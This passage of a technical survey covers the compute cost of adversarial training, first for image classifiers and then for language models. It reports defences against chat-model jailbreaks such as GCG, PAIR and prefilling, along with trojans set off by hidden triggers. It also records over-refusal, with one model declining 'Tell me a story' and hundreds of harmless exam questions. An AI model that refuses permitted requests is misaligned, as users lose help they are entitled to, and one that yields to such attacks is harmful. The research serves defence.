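TRADES needs the extra pass because its loss covers both the clean and the altered image. It also needs the clean probabilities before the search starts, which takes only a forward computation. Code that recomputes those probabilities at every attack step is even slower.

Measured times differ somewhat from this count. A normal backward computation produces gradients for the weights and for the values passed between layers, but an attack doesn't use the weight gradients. Skipping them shortens an attack pass by about a third. Other work, such as loading the images, takes the same time regardless of the number of steps.

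*TAET* (2025), which trains on datasets where some classes have far more images than others, reports 54 seconds per epoch with 5 attack steps, 85 with 10, 208 with 30 and 270 with 40. These times lie almost exactly on a line:

seconds per epoch ≈ 23 + 6.2 · K

Going from 5 to 10 attack steps raised the training time by 57%, less than the 83% expected from the number of passes. Everything except the attack therefore took as long as nearly four attack steps.

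### "Free" adversarial training

PGD training computes the input gradient and the weight gradient in separate passes. A single backward computation can produce both, because the weight update already sends gradients back to the first layer, and the input is only one layer further. "Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), uses every pass for both purposes. To give the attack several steps, it trains on the same batch m times in a row:

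```
δ ← 0
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    repeat m times:
        g, h ← gradients of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input and θ
        δ ← δ + ε · sign(g)
        clip δ to the range from −ε to ε
        θ ← θ − η · h
```

Each weight update now takes one pass, as in ordinary training. The drawback is that the network always trains on a slightly outdated perturbation, computed with the previous weights. On the first replay of a batch, that perturbation was also computed for different images.

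The method also divides the number of epochs by m, so the total computation stays the same. With eight replays, 200 epochs' worth of passes cover the dataset only 25 times. More replays therefore strengthen the attack without lengthening training, but training returns to each image fewer times. The robust accuracies below are measured against twenty-step PGD.

| Replays | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: robust | CIFAR-10: minutes | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: robust |
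|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 | 69.20% | 15.37% |
| 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 | 65.28% | 20.64% |
| 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 | 62.13% | 25.88% |
| 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 | 59.27% | 25.15% |

Robust accuracy peaks at eight replays on both datasets, and clean accuracy falls throughout.

"Free" training gains less from a short schedule than FGSM-RS does. With the fast schedule and mixed precision, Wong and colleagues trained a "free" network in 20.9 minutes. It had about the same robust accuracy as their FGSM-RS network, which took 12.2 minutes, but its clean accuracy was 78.38%, more than five points lower. "Free" training divides the schedule by the number of replays, so a short schedule leaves very few visits to each image, which probably explains the lower clean accuracy. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still used the method to train its robust models.

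### YOPO

YOPO, from *You Only Propagate Once* (2019), reduces the cost of each attack step by confining most of the attack to the first layer. The chain rule splits the input gradient into two factors:

∇ₓL = Jᵀp

Here p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output, and J describes how that output changes with the input. Computing p takes a full pass through the network, but computing J involves only the first layer. YOPO computes p once, holds it fixed for several attack steps through the first layer, and then makes another full pass to update it. For example, five full passes with three steps each give 15 attack steps for little more computation than the five passes alone.

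The steps that reuse p are less accurate than PGD steps because the true p changes as the image changes. They also add little if the first layer is purely linear, such as a plain convolution, because its Jacobian J is then constant and the gradient stays the same until the next full pass. In that case, even with clipping, three of these steps of size α end at the same point as one step of size 3α.

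### How many steps are enough?

Gowal and colleagues ran the most informative test. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, using six different numbers of attack steps, and measured robust accuracy with the same strong combination of attacks they used to compare losses.

| Steps | Step size | Passes | Clean | Robust | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
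| 1 | 10/255 | 2 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 5/255 | 3 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 2.5/255 | 5 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 1.8/255 | 9 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 1.8/255 | 11 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 1.8/255 | 17 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 58.87% |

The second step adds the most robust accuracy. The one-step result is much worse than FGSM-RS gets on its usual 30-epoch schedule, probably because training collapsed on the long schedule and early stopping selected a network from before the collapse. After the second step, the gains shrink quickly. Each extra pass adds about half a point of robust accuracy between 4 and 8 steps, but less than a tenth of a point between 10 and 16.

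The table doesn't completely isolate the effect of the number of steps, because the total distance the attack can move each pixel also varies. With one, two or four steps, that distance is 10/255, so from a random start, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the edge of the budget 62.5% of the time. With eight steps, the distance is 14.3/255 and such a pixel reaches the edge 89% of the time. With ten, it is 17.9/255, which is enough to cross the whole allowed range, so the pixel always reaches the edge. Without extra images, robust accuracy hardly changed between two and four steps, where the distance was the same, and rose by two points at eight, where it was longer. Some of that gain may therefore come from the distance. With extra images, however, going from two to four steps raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points.

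The loss surface also becomes much less curved when training uses four attack steps instead of two. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin et al., 2019) trained the same kind of network with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps and measured how far the loss departs from a straight-line approximation within the budget. The departure was around 10 with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more. Two-step training can evidently give useful robustness on a strongly curved surface, but it seems riskier than using more steps, since one-step training fails when the surface bends.

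#### Steps or epochs?

A fixed amount of compute allows either more attack steps or more epochs. Gowal and colleagues varied the two in separate experiments. Multiplying the passes per update by the number of epochs gives a common measure of compute for comparing them.

| Steps | Epochs | Passes per training image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 550 | 47.25% |
| 2 | 200 | 600 | 47.75% |
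| 4 | 200 | 1,000 | 47.91% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,100 | 49.89% |
| 8 | 200 | 1,800 | 50.05% |
| 10 | 200 | 2,200 | 50.80% |
| 16 | 200 | 3,400 | 51.31% |
| 10 | 400 | 4,400 | 50.16% |

At about 1,000 passes, training with ten steps for 100 epochs gave two points higher robust accuracy than four steps for 200 epochs, but 3.7 points lower clean accuracy. At about 600 passes, using more steps and training for more epochs gave nearly equal results. Past 200 epochs, robust overfitting makes further training harmful, so any remaining compute is better used for more attack steps.

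Other changes can raise robust accuracy by half a point with less compute than going from ten attack steps to sixteen. PGD training with a 20% larger perturbation budget gained one point with no extra passes, and weight averaging gained up to 1.5 points. For TRADES, a 10% larger budget raised robust accuracy from 51.91% to 52.80%, but lowered it slightly when training used extra images.

#### Other tests of steps and step size

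*Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) reports much larger gains from extra steps. Training with ten steps instead of five raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 29.32% to 38.15% for a ResNet, from 37.86% to 48.33% for a wide ResNet, and from 26.00% to 41.35% for a plain convolutional network. Clean accuracy fell by five to nine points. If both training attacks used the same step size, the five-step attack could move only half as far, which would explain such large gains.

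The same experiments suggest that the update rule can matter as much as the number of steps. Replacing the gradient's sign with the gradient itself raised the ten-step ResNet's robust accuracy from 38.15% to 47.16%. However, that baseline is low compared with other groups' PGD-trained ResNets, which have roughly 50% robust accuracy under stronger attacks. Part of the gain may therefore only make up for poor settings.

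*Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that splitting the attack into more than about five steps barely made it stronger, even against adversarially trained networks. It concluded that training with five steps works about as well as training with thirty.

### Larger budgets need more steps

A rough calculation shows why the useful number of steps depends on the budget. For a smooth loss, the error of a straight-line approximation grows with the square of the distance. If K steps cover a distance of ε, each step has an error proportional to (ε/K)², and the K errors add up to

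K · (ε/K)² = ε²/K

Keeping the total error the same when the budget doubles therefore takes four times as many steps. This calculation does not account for the network adapting to the attack it trains on.

In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 results, ten steps also beat two, by 1.6 points at 8/255 and by 23 points at 16/255. Adding GradAlign to the two-step training cut the gap at 16/255 to 3.4 points. At large budgets, then, extra steps mainly protect against failure, and a good penalty can provide much of that protection instead.

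The perturbation budget used for testing also affects which training method looks better. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) compared one-step and seven-step training with perturbations limited by Euclidean length. The one-step networks were more accurate against small perturbations and the seven-step networks against large ones. This is expected because robust accuracy at a budget of zero is clean accuracy, and weaker training attacks usually reduce clean accuracy less.

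### Attacks that vary their strength

With a fixed number of steps, every image gets the same amount of search at every stage of training. Friendly adversarial training, which Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, instead stops the search for an image soon after the network misclassifies it. If half the images stop after two steps and the rest take all ten, the average is six. This saves computation only if the code removes finished images from the batch, since otherwise the whole batch runs until its last image is done.

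Stopping the attack early also changes what the network learns, because it trains on images just across the decision boundary instead of those with the highest loss. The experiments behind MART partly support this. Using a weaker attack on misclassified images did little harm, but using one on correctly classified images reduced robustness. Friendly training weakens the attack on both kinds, and weakening it on the correctly classified images could reduce robustness.

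Another approach strengthens the attack as training goes on. A 2019 version by Yisen Wang and colleagues uses the FOSC, which measures how far a search is from converging, and requires better convergence in later epochs. This makes sense because a new network's loss is nearly linear, so one step finds almost the same examples as ten. Using one step for the first half of training and ten for the second would cut the average from 11 passes to 6.5. However, the one-step phase has to end before training collapses, which can happen after about twenty epochs with plain FGSM at 8/255.

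#### Setting the step size for each image

Other methods keep the number of steps fixed and change their size. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) gives each image its own step size in one-step training. Its steps averaged 10.8/255, against 8/255 in the FGSM-RS version it was compared with, so the attack was stronger overall.

A random start works poorly for images with short steps. By the earlier formula for the mean change, a step of 4/255 from a random start moves a pixel by only 3.5/255 on average when the budget is 8/255. The method therefore starts from the perturbation the same image received in the previous epoch, so short steps can add up over several epochs to reach any point in the budget.

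*Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) chose the step size in ten-step PGD with a line search, which tries a long step and shortens it until the loss rises enough. On MNIST, this increased robust accuracy from 87.33% to 88.71%. The line search also strengthened the attack on an ordinary PGD-trained network, lowering the network's accuracy by more than 1.2 points. Trying several step lengths takes extra forward passes, so the comparison doesn't use equal compute.

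Adaptive steps can also depend on perturbations that exceed the budget. When Teymourian and colleagues clipped SORA's total perturbation to the budget on PathMNIST, clean accuracy rose by two points but accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.56% to 34.08%. SORA also moves each pixel by a random share of the step, and removing that feature lowered robust accuracy there by only 0.2 points.

### The FastAT Benchmark

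Published fast methods are hard to compare because their schedules, networks and stopping rules differ. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained each for 100 epochs with three random seeds, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a closely related network on Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy and training time for seven of the methods, with standard deviations for CIFAR-10.

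| Method | CIFAR-10 | Seconds | CIFAR-100 | Seconds | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 | 21.42% | 2,066 | 16.33% | 8,129 |
| "Free" training | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 1,979 | 21.76% | 1,981 | 13.51% | 8,293 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 | 24.86% | 2,063 | 18.79% | 8,163 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 | 25.37% | 5,613 | 17.87% | 35,944 |
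| LIET | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 | 26.64% | 2,344 | 19.88% | 11,463 |
| PGD training | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 | 21.44% | 6,724 | 17.04% | 28,575 |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 26.90% | 7,015 | 19.77% | 28,573 |

LIET comes within half a point of the best PGD result on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and slightly exceeds it on Tiny-ImageNet, while taking 33% to 40% as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign, which uses a single attack step and a penalty, took longer than either version of PGD training and gave less robustness than the version with averaging.

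#### Which PGD result to compare with

N-FGSM is 3.4 points ahead of PGD training without averaging on CIFAR-10, but 2.7 points behind PGD training with averaging. Which method is better therefore depends on which version of PGD training is the fair comparison.

Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method, yet they list PGD training both with and without it. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD training used 1.30 GB of memory, while PGD training with averaging, FGSM-RS and N-FGSM each used 1.39 GB. The gap is the same on Tiny-ImageNet, at 4.47 GB against 4.56 GB. Averaging requires memory for an extra copy of the weights, so the one-step methods probably used it and plain PGD training did not. FGSM-RS should therefore be compared with PGD training with averaging, which it trails by 7.4 points.

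In Pan and Yao's benchmark, averaging added 6.2 points to PGD training on CIFAR-10 for about 1% more time, and it lowered clean accuracy by three points. The gain is larger than that from most changes to the attack, and about four times what Gowal and colleagues measured. The learning-rate schedule may explain part of the difference, because Pan and Yao use a smooth schedule while Gowal and colleagues cut the rate in steps. Without averaging, Gowal and colleagues got 47.49% robust accuracy with a smooth cosine schedule, compared with 50.80% with the stepped one. With averaging, extra images and a larger network, the cosine schedule did slightly better than the stepped one. Averaging in the benchmark may therefore partly compensate for a schedule that works badly with plain PGD training.

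#### How many PGD steps?

The paper does not state how many steps its PGD training used, but the training times suggest seven. Averaged PGD training took 3.7 times as long as FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10, 3.4 times on CIFAR-100 and 3.5 times on Tiny-ImageNet. Based on the number of passes through the network, the ratio should be 4 with seven steps and 5.5 with ten. If the attack skips the weight gradients, the ratios should be 3.4 and 4.6. Overhead that doesn't depend on the attack also lowers the ratio, so ten steps remain possible, but on CIFAR-10 that overhead would have to take up at least a quarter of the FGSM-RS training time.

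Averaged PGD training with seven steps might still improve a little with a stronger attack, so LIET's small lead on Tiny-ImageNet doesn't show that one step can beat a well-tuned search with ten or more.

#### What the averages hide

Pan and Yao kept the network with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. This is a reasonable way to choose a model, but it hides collapses. Plain FGSM training reaches 37.28% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 in their benchmark, although it normally ends near zero at this budget. Its clean accuracy of 69.17% suggests that the chosen networks came from early in training. The reported time still covers all 100 epochs.

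Selection with a validation attack does not catch every failure. ELLE, a one-step method that penalises a curved loss, averaged 50.74% accuracy under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 but only 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give that AutoAttack mean and standard deviation. The validation attack evidently overestimated the robustness of at least one network.

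A method's ranking can also change with the dataset. NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, reached 50.10% on CIFAR-10, just behind averaged PGD training. On CIFAR-100 it reached 14.41%, about half the result for averaged PGD training.

On CIFAR-100, averaged PGD training had 57.62% accuracy on clean images and LIET had 50.47%. The PGD network was also slightly more accurate under attack. FGSM-PGI had 56.61% clean accuracy and 26.29% accuracy under AutoAttack, and it trained in 38% of the time that averaged PGD training took. However, its stored perturbations take a lot of memory on larger datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet it used 18.57 GB, four times as much as PGD training.

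### ImageNet and larger training sets

The computation that attack steps require is most visible on ImageNet. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained a ResNet-152 for 110 epochs on 128 graphics cards, with perturbations of up to 16/255. Their attack took 30 steps toward a randomly chosen wrong class, so each update required 31 passes. They then tried fewer steps and tested every network with 2,000-step PGD.

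| Training steps | Attacked images only | Clean and attacked images mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 0.0% |

When the network trained only on attacked images, going from 5 attack steps to 30 raised accuracy by 3.3 points but required about five times as many passes. These accuracies are for targeted attacks and aren't comparable with results for untargeted ones, because making the network predict one particular wrong class out of 999 is much harder than causing any error.

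With mixed training, which uses both clean and attacked images, whether the network had any robustness depended on the number of attack steps. Xie and Yuille attributed this to batch normalisation. Clean and attacked images have different batch statistics, so a shared estimate fits neither. With separate normalisation layers, mixed training reached 38.3% robustness with 30 steps and still reached 31.2% with five. The failure to gain robustness was also much less common at smaller perturbation budgets, and they saw no cases at 8/255.

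Xie and Yuille trained one network on mixed images with logit pairing and ten attack steps. It had 47.3% accuracy under ten-step PGD but 3.3% under 2,000 steps, a failure that a short test attack would have missed. Training with 30 steps raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack to 23.0%, but accuracy under the ten-step attack rose only to 48.8%.

Deepening the network from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, the same gain as increasing the attack from 10 to 30 steps. If the time per pass grows in proportion to depth, each pass through the deeper network takes about 2.2 times as long, while the longer attack requires 2.8 times as many passes.

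Attacks that need less compute have let smaller groups do adversarial training on ImageNet, mostly at much smaller perturbation budgets. "Free" training took about 50 hours to reach 43% robust accuracy at 2/255, and FGSM-RS took 12. On ImageNet-100 at 8/255, a harder test, Teymourian and colleagues reported in 2026 that SORA had 57.26% clean accuracy, about eight points more than N-FGSM and nine more than AAER. Its AutoAttack accuracy was also slightly higher than theirs, but 18.56% is still low for a problem with 100 classes instead of 1,000.

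Researchers have not reduced the number of attack steps to train the most robust CIFAR-10 models. Bartoldson and colleagues kept ten steps while training on up to 300 million synthetic images. But in experiments by Gowal and colleagues, extra data improved robustness more than extra steps did. Two-step training with 500,000 additional images reached 53.93% robust accuracy, compared with 51.31% for sixteen-step training without them.

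## The same choices in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. It converts each token to a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes only with these lists. An attack can't move a token slightly toward another, because the vocabulary contains nothing between "cat" and "dog", but it can use gradients to change the embeddings. Most adversarial training of language models works this way, though some methods instead change the activations, the numbers that later layers compute.

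*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason to avoid changing the words themselves, which is that it is hard to be sure an automatic replacement keeps the correct label. For example, "inexpensive" can replace "cheap" in a comment on a hotel's prices, but not in one on its furniture.

The budget limits how far each embedding moves, but it no longer means that a person wouldn't notice the change, since people don't read embeddings. *MixAT* (2025) points out that an altered embedding generally matches no real token. Only someone with the model's weights can make such a change directly.

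Suppose embeddings have two numbers and one token's embedding is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. With a budget of 0.1, the projection shrinks a change of (0.09, 0.12), which has length 0.15, to (0.06, 0.08). Another token at (−0.8, 0.6) is 1.41 away, so the attack can cover only 7% of the distance to it. The claim by Zhu and colleagues that their embedding attack is strictly stronger than an attack on text holds only if the budget is large enough to reach other tokens. An attacker can also add words to a prompt, which no change to the existing embeddings can reproduce. Whether training on embeddings protects against attacks on text therefore has to be tested.

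### FreeLB, SMART and ALUM

Researchers designed the early methods mainly to make BERT and RoBERTa more accurate on ordinary text. These language models are fine-tuned for tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

FreeLB searches for the perturbation that gives the highest task loss. Like "free" adversarial training, it gets the weight gradient from every attack pass, but it averages these gradients and updates the weights only after the last pass. The perturbation is therefore never outdated, and the model trains on every point where the search computed a gradient. With K attack steps, FreeLB takes K passes, one fewer than PGD training.

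RoBERTa's fine-tuning also uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, so each attack step would normally be computed on a slightly different model. FreeLB keeps the same parts off throughout a search. This raised its score on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, from 69.3 to 71.1.

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) instead searches for the largest change in the prediction, as TRADES and virtual adversarial training do. It measures this change by adding the KL divergences in both directions. The search starts from slight noise, as in TRADES, and takes one step. The budget lets each number change by at most 0.00001, but the step would move the number with the largest gradient by 0.001, a hundred times as far. Any number whose gradient is at least 2% of the largest can therefore cross the whole allowed range, so the step is almost the same as FGSM's.

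The table gives scores for RoBERTa-large on three tasks. MNLI and RTE both test whether one sentence follows from another, but MNLI has 393,000 training examples and RTE has only 2,500.

| Fine-tuning | What the attack seeks | MNLI | RTE | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | n/a | 90.2 | 86.6 | 68.0 |
| PGD training | Highest loss | 90.5 | 87.4 | 69.7 |
| "Free" training | Highest loss | 90.0 | 86.7 | 68.8 |
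| FreeLB | Highest loss | 90.6 | 88.1 | 71.1 |
| SMART | Largest change | 91.1 | 92.0 | 70.6 |

SMART also changes the optimiser, penalising weight updates that alter the model's predictions too much, so its lead on two tasks doesn't show that the largest change is the better target. In tests on a smaller BERT model, ordinary fine-tuning scored 63.5 on RTE and SMART scored 71.2. Without the adversarial penalty, SMART still scored 70.8. The adversarial penalty mattered more on MNLI, where removing it lowered the score from 85.6 to 84.8, close to the 84.5 of ordinary fine-tuning.

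Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, extended the approach to pre-training, in which BERT learns to fill in missing words. Their method, ALUM, uses the virtual adversarial training loss with one attack step, and sets the penalty weight α to 10 for pre-training and 1 for fine-tuning. They trained one model normally for 500,000 updates and then with ALUM for another 500,000. It scored 90.8 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, compared with 89.6 for a model trained normally for roughly the same time.

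Liu and colleagues argue that the largest change is a better target when labels are unreliable. For example, if the missing word in "a cup of ___" was "tea", the training label counts "coffee" as wrong, although it fits equally well. As evidence, they report that pre-training benefits from a large α. This result supports the penalty but doesn't compare the two targets directly.

Unlike in most image experiments, these methods raised accuracy on clean inputs. The very small budgets of SMART and ALUM probably contribute, since they require predictions to be smooth only close to each input. Liu and colleagues also suggest that changes to embeddings may stay closer to realistic inputs than changes to pixels do.

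### One update for a chat model

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often reword a request or add text to it so that the model answers. An earlier defence, R2D2, trained models on attacks made of real tokens. Finding each attack took 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced this search with ten gradient-sign steps on the embeddings, which take ten forward and ten backward computations. Each training example has a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. One update of their method CAT runs as follows, leaving out cut-offs that stop the first two loss terms from dominating:

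```
for each batch of harmful requests x and ordinary requests u:
    e ← embeddings of the tokens in x
    initialise δ
    repeat 10 times:
        g ← gradient of log P(harmful answer | e + δ) with respect to δ
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
        shrink each token's change to length ε if it is longer
    loss ← − 0.5 · log P(refusal | e + δ)
           + 0.5 · log P(harmful answer | e + δ)
           − log P(helpful answer | u)
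    update the weights to lower the loss
```

This attack makes one particular wrong answer more likely, rather than maximizing the loss on the correct answer or the change in the prediction. With only two classes, this is the same as making the right answer less likely. But a chat model has countless possible answers, so an attack that only makes a refusal less likely may produce nonsense instead of a harmful answer.

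Xhonneux and colleagues set the budget to between 0.05 and 0.3 times the average length of the model's token embeddings, though the paper gives two different values for some models. About seven-eighths of the training data are ordinary requests. Without these requests, a model can lower the first two terms of the loss by refusing everything.

Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests. It compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original and minimises

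( h − 1/(2β) )²

Here h measures how much training has increased the log-probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer, comparing the trained model on the attacked request with the frozen copy on the clean one. With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer are e², or about 7.4, times the frozen copy's odds. Increasing h beyond 2 raises the loss, which discourages extreme changes to the model.

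### Robustness, helpfulness and cost

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 40 harmful requests. The table shows how often two attacks, GCG and PAIR, succeeded. GCG searches for tokens to append to the request, while PAIR uses another language model to reword it. The table also shows the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered and its score on MT-Bench, a test of answer quality scored out of ten.

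| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 25% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |
| Gemma-2B | Original | 70% | 27.5% | 100% | 5.76 |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% | 4.64 |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 4.58 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
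| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |

Training on embeddings clearly helped against attacks on text, though less reliably against PAIR than against GCG. The attack steps were essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request. An unbounded attack on the embeddings broke every model. If it had failed, that would have been a sign of gradient masking.

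With only 40 attempts, however, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and under GCG, with a p-value of 0.0075. Those two figures are consistent with a sample of only four models.

Helpfulness is easy to overestimate too. A model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please", apparently because its harmful training requests were mostly commands. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore wrote a set of harmless requests as commands, and the model answered only 42.5% of them. Standard exams often omit chat formatting, so they can miss this problem. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the formatting to 5,700 exam questions, the R2D2 model refused 308. A model of the same size trained on embeddings refused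 217, so the newer method reduces excessive refusals but does not eliminate them.

A full training run took 165.6 million forward and backward passes, counted separately, with R2D2, 553,000 with CAPO and 234,000 with CAT. Part of the difference is that R2D2's search takes about 128 times as many passes per attacked example as the search in CAPO and CAT. Much of the rest comes from the number of attacked examples used in training, which was 64,000 for R2D2, about 23,000 for CAPO and about 6,200 for CAT.

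### Attacks on activations

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) moved the attack from the inputs to the activations. They wanted to prevent failures that developers don't know about, including trojans, which are hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger. Later layers represent text more abstractly, so changing their activations may imitate the effect of prompts nobody has thought to try. The attack raises the loss on the desired behaviour without targeting a particular harmful answer.

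Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) added such a target in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They ran PGD on the activations at four layers, changing only the positions that belong to the request, with a separate limit on the length of the perturbation at each layer. They chose these limits by trying a range of values. The attack made the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely, and the weight update did the reverse.

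Their strongest method attacks both embeddings and activations. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B; those for the trained models are averages over three seeds. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the beginning of the model's answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.7% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 100% |
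| Refusal training | 3.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 63.9% | 100% |
| Refusal training with both attacks | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 61.3% | 99.8% |

Refusal training without attacks produced most of the improvement against GCG and prefilling, but it made PAIR more successful. Adding the attacks reduced all three success rates and lowered the exam score by 2.6 points. The Llama-3 comparison doesn't include a model trained with embedding attacks alone, so it can't show how much the activation attacks add.

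Training with an untargeted attack instead of the targeted one gave similar or slightly worse protection in most cases, but much worse protection against GCG and prefilling. It did less harm to general performance.

Training with activation attacks also helped against hidden triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues scored responses with a reward model, which gives safer answers higher scores. One model with a planted trigger averaged −12.9 on prompts containing the trigger. Ordinary preference training that made no use of the trigger raised the average to −8.7, and adding activation attacks to that training raised it to 2.7.

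Training with both attacks took nine times as many computations as refusal training alone, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. These counts ignore how many computations run in parallel, so the measured gap was much smaller. In a comparison on Llama-2, R2D2 took about 36 times as many GPU hours as training with both attacks.

Success rates from different papers aren't comparable because they depend on which program judges the answers. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, the main judge counted 8.9% of PAIR attacks on the original Llama-3 as successful, but the HarmBench classifier, which Xhonneux and colleagues used, counted 54.0%.

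### How far the loss resembles TRADES

Like TRADES, these methods combine a loss on attacked inputs with a loss on clean inputs, and the balance between them affects how much ordinary performance the model loses. TRADES uses the same image for both losses, while the chat methods with a separate benign term use different requests for each. Their clean loss preserves the model's answers to ordinary questions but doesn't teach it the right response to the clean version of a harmful request.

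For Llama-3, Sheshadri and colleagues use a KL divergence as the clean term, but it has a different purpose from the one in TRADES. Writing p₀ for the original model's predictions, the two are:

- TRADES: KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )
- Sheshadri and colleagues: KL( p₀(u) ‖ p(u) )

TRADES makes a model robust by comparing its predictions on a clean input and an attacked version of that input. Sheshadri and colleagues instead compare two models' predictions on the same clean request, to keep the new model close to the old one. Their method gets its robustness from training on the attacked request with a fixed correct answer, as in PGD training. SMART and ALUM are much closer to TRADES.

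### One step or ten

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma using CAPO with a single attack step, its size equal to the full perturbation budget. By their formula, this takes three passes per attacked example, compared with twelve for ten steps. GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 points with one step and 52.5 with ten, but the difference amounts to only four requests, too few to conclude that one step is better. MMLU accuracy fell by 2.5 points with one step and 1.4 with ten.

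This is weak evidence that one step may be enough. It covers one small model and one test attack, and Xhonneux and colleagues call it preliminary. No controlled study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the number of attack steps when training chat models, or to compare one-step with multi-step training across several models and attacks.

*MixAT* combines attacks on embeddings with attacks on real text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MixAT takes about as long to run as CAT and CAPO. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies why training on altered embeddings protects models against attacks on text. Its theory covers simplified transformers trained on linear regression, and it tests a method based on this theory on six language models.

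No one appears to have reported catastrophic overfitting in this setting either, but the existing experiments could easily miss it. CAPO's main runs lasted only 360 weight updates, whereas plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 typically collapsed after thousands. GCG succeeded only about 7.5% of the time against the one-step Gemma model, which suggests that the model hadn't collapsed. A more direct test would be to run one-step training for longer, attack the embeddings throughout with many steps at the same budget, and check whether the harmful answer suddenly becomes likely again.
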